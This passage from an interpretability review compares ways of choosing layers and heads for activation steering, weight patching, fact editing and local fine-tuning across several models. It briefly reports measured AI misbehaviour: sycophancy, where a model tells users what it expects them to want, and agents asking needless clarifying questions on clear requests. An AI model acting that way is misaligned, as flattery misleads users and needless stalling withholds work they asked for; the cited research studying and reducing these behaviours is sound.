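They averaged the scores over 50 pairs of prompts, then steered the highest-scoring heads. A response counted as a success only if AI judges gave it top marks for the intended property, fluency and relevance. The table shows success rates with difference-of-means vectors, averaged over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads.

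| Task | Model | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sycophancy | Qwen-14B | 78% | 66% | 64% |
| Less sycophancy | OLMo-13B | 70% | 64% | 53% |
| Less sycophancy | SOLAR-10.7B | 79% | 71% | 60% |
| Verse | Qwen-14B | 28% | 17% | 17% |
| Verse | OLMo-13B | 34% | 12% | 11% |
| Verse | SOLAR-10.7B | 46% | 15% | 13% |

Patching had the best average over 120 settings in all six cases, and its advantage was largest for verse. However, a high average reflects success across many settings, and someone steering a model needs only one that works. Steering the 10% of Qwen's heads chosen by patching towards verse at strength 5 succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 12% for a random 10%. At strength 10, the chosen heads succeeded 34% of the time and the random ones 82%. Steering every head at strength 2 worked every time. Causal selection therefore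 made it possible to steer with fewer heads and less force, but other methods could also produce verse.

The method of steering also mattered. When the researchers overwrote activations with an average instead of adding a difference, heads chosen by probes did better for verse in Qwen (45% against 20%) and SOLAR (33% against 13%). When they steered with difference-of-means vectors, at least one of their three causal ways of choosing heads beat the baselines in 94% of comparisons. With a trained intervention, this fell to 44%, which fits Wang and Veitch's finding that training can make up for a poor choice of location.

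One of the three ways of choosing heads to steer was to remove each head and measure how this changed the relative probability of the two responses. Steering the heads chosen this way had an average success rate of 26% across all tasks, including one on refusing requests, which was no better than the 27% for random heads. The heads that a model needs for a behaviour can therefore be poor places to steer it, which is a reason against choosing a steering layer from an ablation experiment.

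The sycophancy result is also ambiguous. The original prompt says that the user loves a haiku, the contrasting prompt says that the user hates it, and steering counts as a success if the response is more critical. A vector that represents "the user hates this" would pass the test, even though the model would still be telling the user what it expects them to want to hear. On a separate set of sycophancy questions, steering succeeded only 10% to 30% of the time.

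### A layer chosen from eye movements

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CogSteer*, chose layers without any causal test. They reduced each layer's activation at a word to one number and correlated it with eye-tracking measurements from people reading, such as how long a reader looked at each word. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, the correlation peaked in the middle third of the layers, which they take as a sign that these layers integrate the meaning of a text.

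They then fine-tuned small added modules at single layers in the middle third and kept the layer with the best score on validation data. The eye movements only narrowed the search, from 32 layers to about 11 in Llama 2. On a set of language-understanding tests, adapting one layer of Llama 2 averaged 80.5, against 78.7 for adapting all layers. In Mistral-7B the scores were 83.2 and 77.3, but in GPT-2 Large adapting all layers was slightly better, with 77.1 against 75.8.

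Most of Llama 2's gain came from two small datasets, where training fewer weights may simply have reduced overfitting. Word length and frequency could also explain the correlation with eye movements, because people look longer at long or rare words and a model's activations reflect both properties. To find out whether the eye data helped, a researcher could run the same validation search over 11 layers spread evenly through the model.

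### Decisions that become readable before they can be changed

Probes can reveal a decision at layers where changing it has no effect. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied this in AI agents that are given a request, such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam", and a list of three items. The agent should act if only one item fits and ask if the request is ambiguous, but many models ask even when the request is clear.

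The researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether the model was about to ask. Then they set the residual stream's component along the probe's direction beyond its typical value when the model acts instead of asking. They chose the layer on training examples and tested it on new ones.

| Model | Layers | Best layer | Depth | Questions turned into actions |
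|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 28 | 78% | 97% |
| gemma-2-2b | 26 | 21 | 81% | 83% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 21 | 66% | 72% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 40 | 22 | 55% | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 22 | 55% | 100% |

In every model, probes could read the decision at much earlier layers than those where the direction had a causal effect. In Qwen, the intervention changed no decisions at layer 12 or layer 20, but it changed 23% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 28. The gap arises because later layers can gather the information again from the rest of the prompt. Okamoto and Sarti found a similar gap for a model's estimate of its conversation partner's expertise, probably for the same reason.

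The random-direction control is weaker than the headline figures suggest, because Zavattari and colleagues ran it only with a milder version of the intervention. Random directions changed no decisions at the best layers, but the real intervention in its milder version changed 75% in Phi-4 and only 12% to 20% in the other four models. Finding the right layer also evidently doesn't determine which direction to use there. In gemma, a direction computed from instructions to always ask or never ask changed all 76 decisions at the milder setting, while the probe's direction changed nine.

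### Using another model's layer number

A layer number that works in one model may not work in another. Layer 28, for example, doesn't exist in Gemma, which has only 26 layers. Converting the number to a share of the model's depth doesn't solve the problem. Mistral-Nemo's best depth, 55%, corresponds to layer 20 in Qwen, where the intervention had no effect. A transfer can also succeed by luck. Qwen's best depth, 78%, corresponds to layer 31 in Phi-4, where every layer tested from 22 to 34 worked.

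Other steering experiments show similar variation. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that the best layers for steering seven behaviours were 35% to 52% of the way through two Llama models and Mistral, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. The best layer also differed slightly between behaviours in the same model.

The best layer for steering can differ even between two versions of the same model. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), the best layer for steering Qwen-2.5-32B towards analogies was 45 in the base model and 25 in the version trained to follow instructions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it was layer 18 in both versions. In Gemma-2-9B, it was layer 5 in the base model and layer 18 in the instruction-trained version, but steering the base model hardly worked at any layer, so the layer 5 result means little.

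*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that the best steering layers in three multimodal models all fell between 48% and 74% of the way through, a narrower range than the 29% to 100% for the best probing layers. The steering range would still include about eight layers in a 32-layer model, so a published layer number can help researchers decide where to start, but they still need to search for the best layer in their own model.

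### Layers that only receive the result

Copying a layer's activations can transfer an ability that training created in another layer. Suppose training teaches an MLP in layer 5 to recognise the instruction "write in capitals", and an attention head in layer 15, whose weights training didn't change, carries that information to the final position. Copying the head's activation from the trained model into the untrained one supplies that information, so the untrained model starts writing in capitals, but copying the head's weights does nothing because they are the same in both models.

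In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this difference to look for the source of an ability. They give the same prompt to a base model and a version trained to follow instructions, and copy the weights of one head or neuron from the trained model into the base model. Then they measure how far this moves the residual stream towards a vector that represents the instruction.

When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to write in capital letters, activation patching mainly picked out heads in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more, and removing them also did more harm. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also traced which neurons fed into the 20 most important heads. Across six kinds of instruction, weight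 patching had selected about 35% of these neurons on average.

Weight patching can only find what training changed. Nepal and colleagues found that Qwen needs the same layers for mathematics before and after training in reasoning, but the improvements from that training may be in other layers. Copying layer 23's weights from the reasoning-trained version into the base model would help show whether that layer contains any of the improvement.

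### When to let localisation guide an intervention

For steering, causal scores are most useful when the vector is a simple average and the researcher wants to change only a few components, and only slightly. The final choice of components should still come from a search on validation prompts that also tries random components and all components at once. If the vector is trained, a localisation experiment may add nothing.

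Localisation can also help decide when to steer. Zavattari and colleagues intervened only when Qwen's activations indicated both that the model represented the request as clear and that it was about to ask a question. In three tests of 200 requests, errors fell from 91 to 24, from 86 to 17 and from 95 to 16, and the model still asked nearly all the necessary questions. Telling the model in its prompt not to ask unnecessary questions made the problem worse.

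For replacing a fact, trying each layer on a sample of facts is safer than trusting a causal trace. Erasing a fact is different, because a model may stop stating a fact that an attacker could still recover. Hase and colleagues' erasure test measured only the probability of the answer, not whether an attacker could recover it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes that edits will be more robust if they target the layers that look a fact up, since editing only the later parts that extract the answer leaves the knowledge in the residual stream. This is hard to check because nobody normally knows where a model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a testbed that avoids this problem by fixing the storage location before the model is trained on the data.

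Fine-tuning only the causal layers has unpredictable results. Zavattari and colleagues trained two versions of each model on the same corrections, changing only the layers around the causal site in one and all layers in the other. A version passed if it asked fewer unnecessary questions, still asked the necessary ones and retained its general abilities. Most models had three attempts.

| Model | Causal layers only | All layers |
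|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | passed 3 of 3 | passed 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | passed 0 of 1 | passed 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | passed 0 of 3 | passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | passed 0 of 3 | passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | passed 1 of 3 | passed 3 of 3 |

With 8 to 12 trainable layers, Gemma learned never to ask clarifying questions. It needed 18 of its 26 layers to learn to ask only when a request was ambiguous, while Qwen learned this with 8 of its 36. Two rules for predicting which models would benefit from local training both failed on new models.

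The same experiment would be worth running on mathematics. A researcher could train separate copies of Qwen-2.5-7B on the same worked solutions, updating only layer 23 in one copy, a different single layer in each of several others, and the whole model in another, then test each copy on new problems and on unrelated tasks. Singling out layer 23 would be justified only if training it worked better than training the other single layers.
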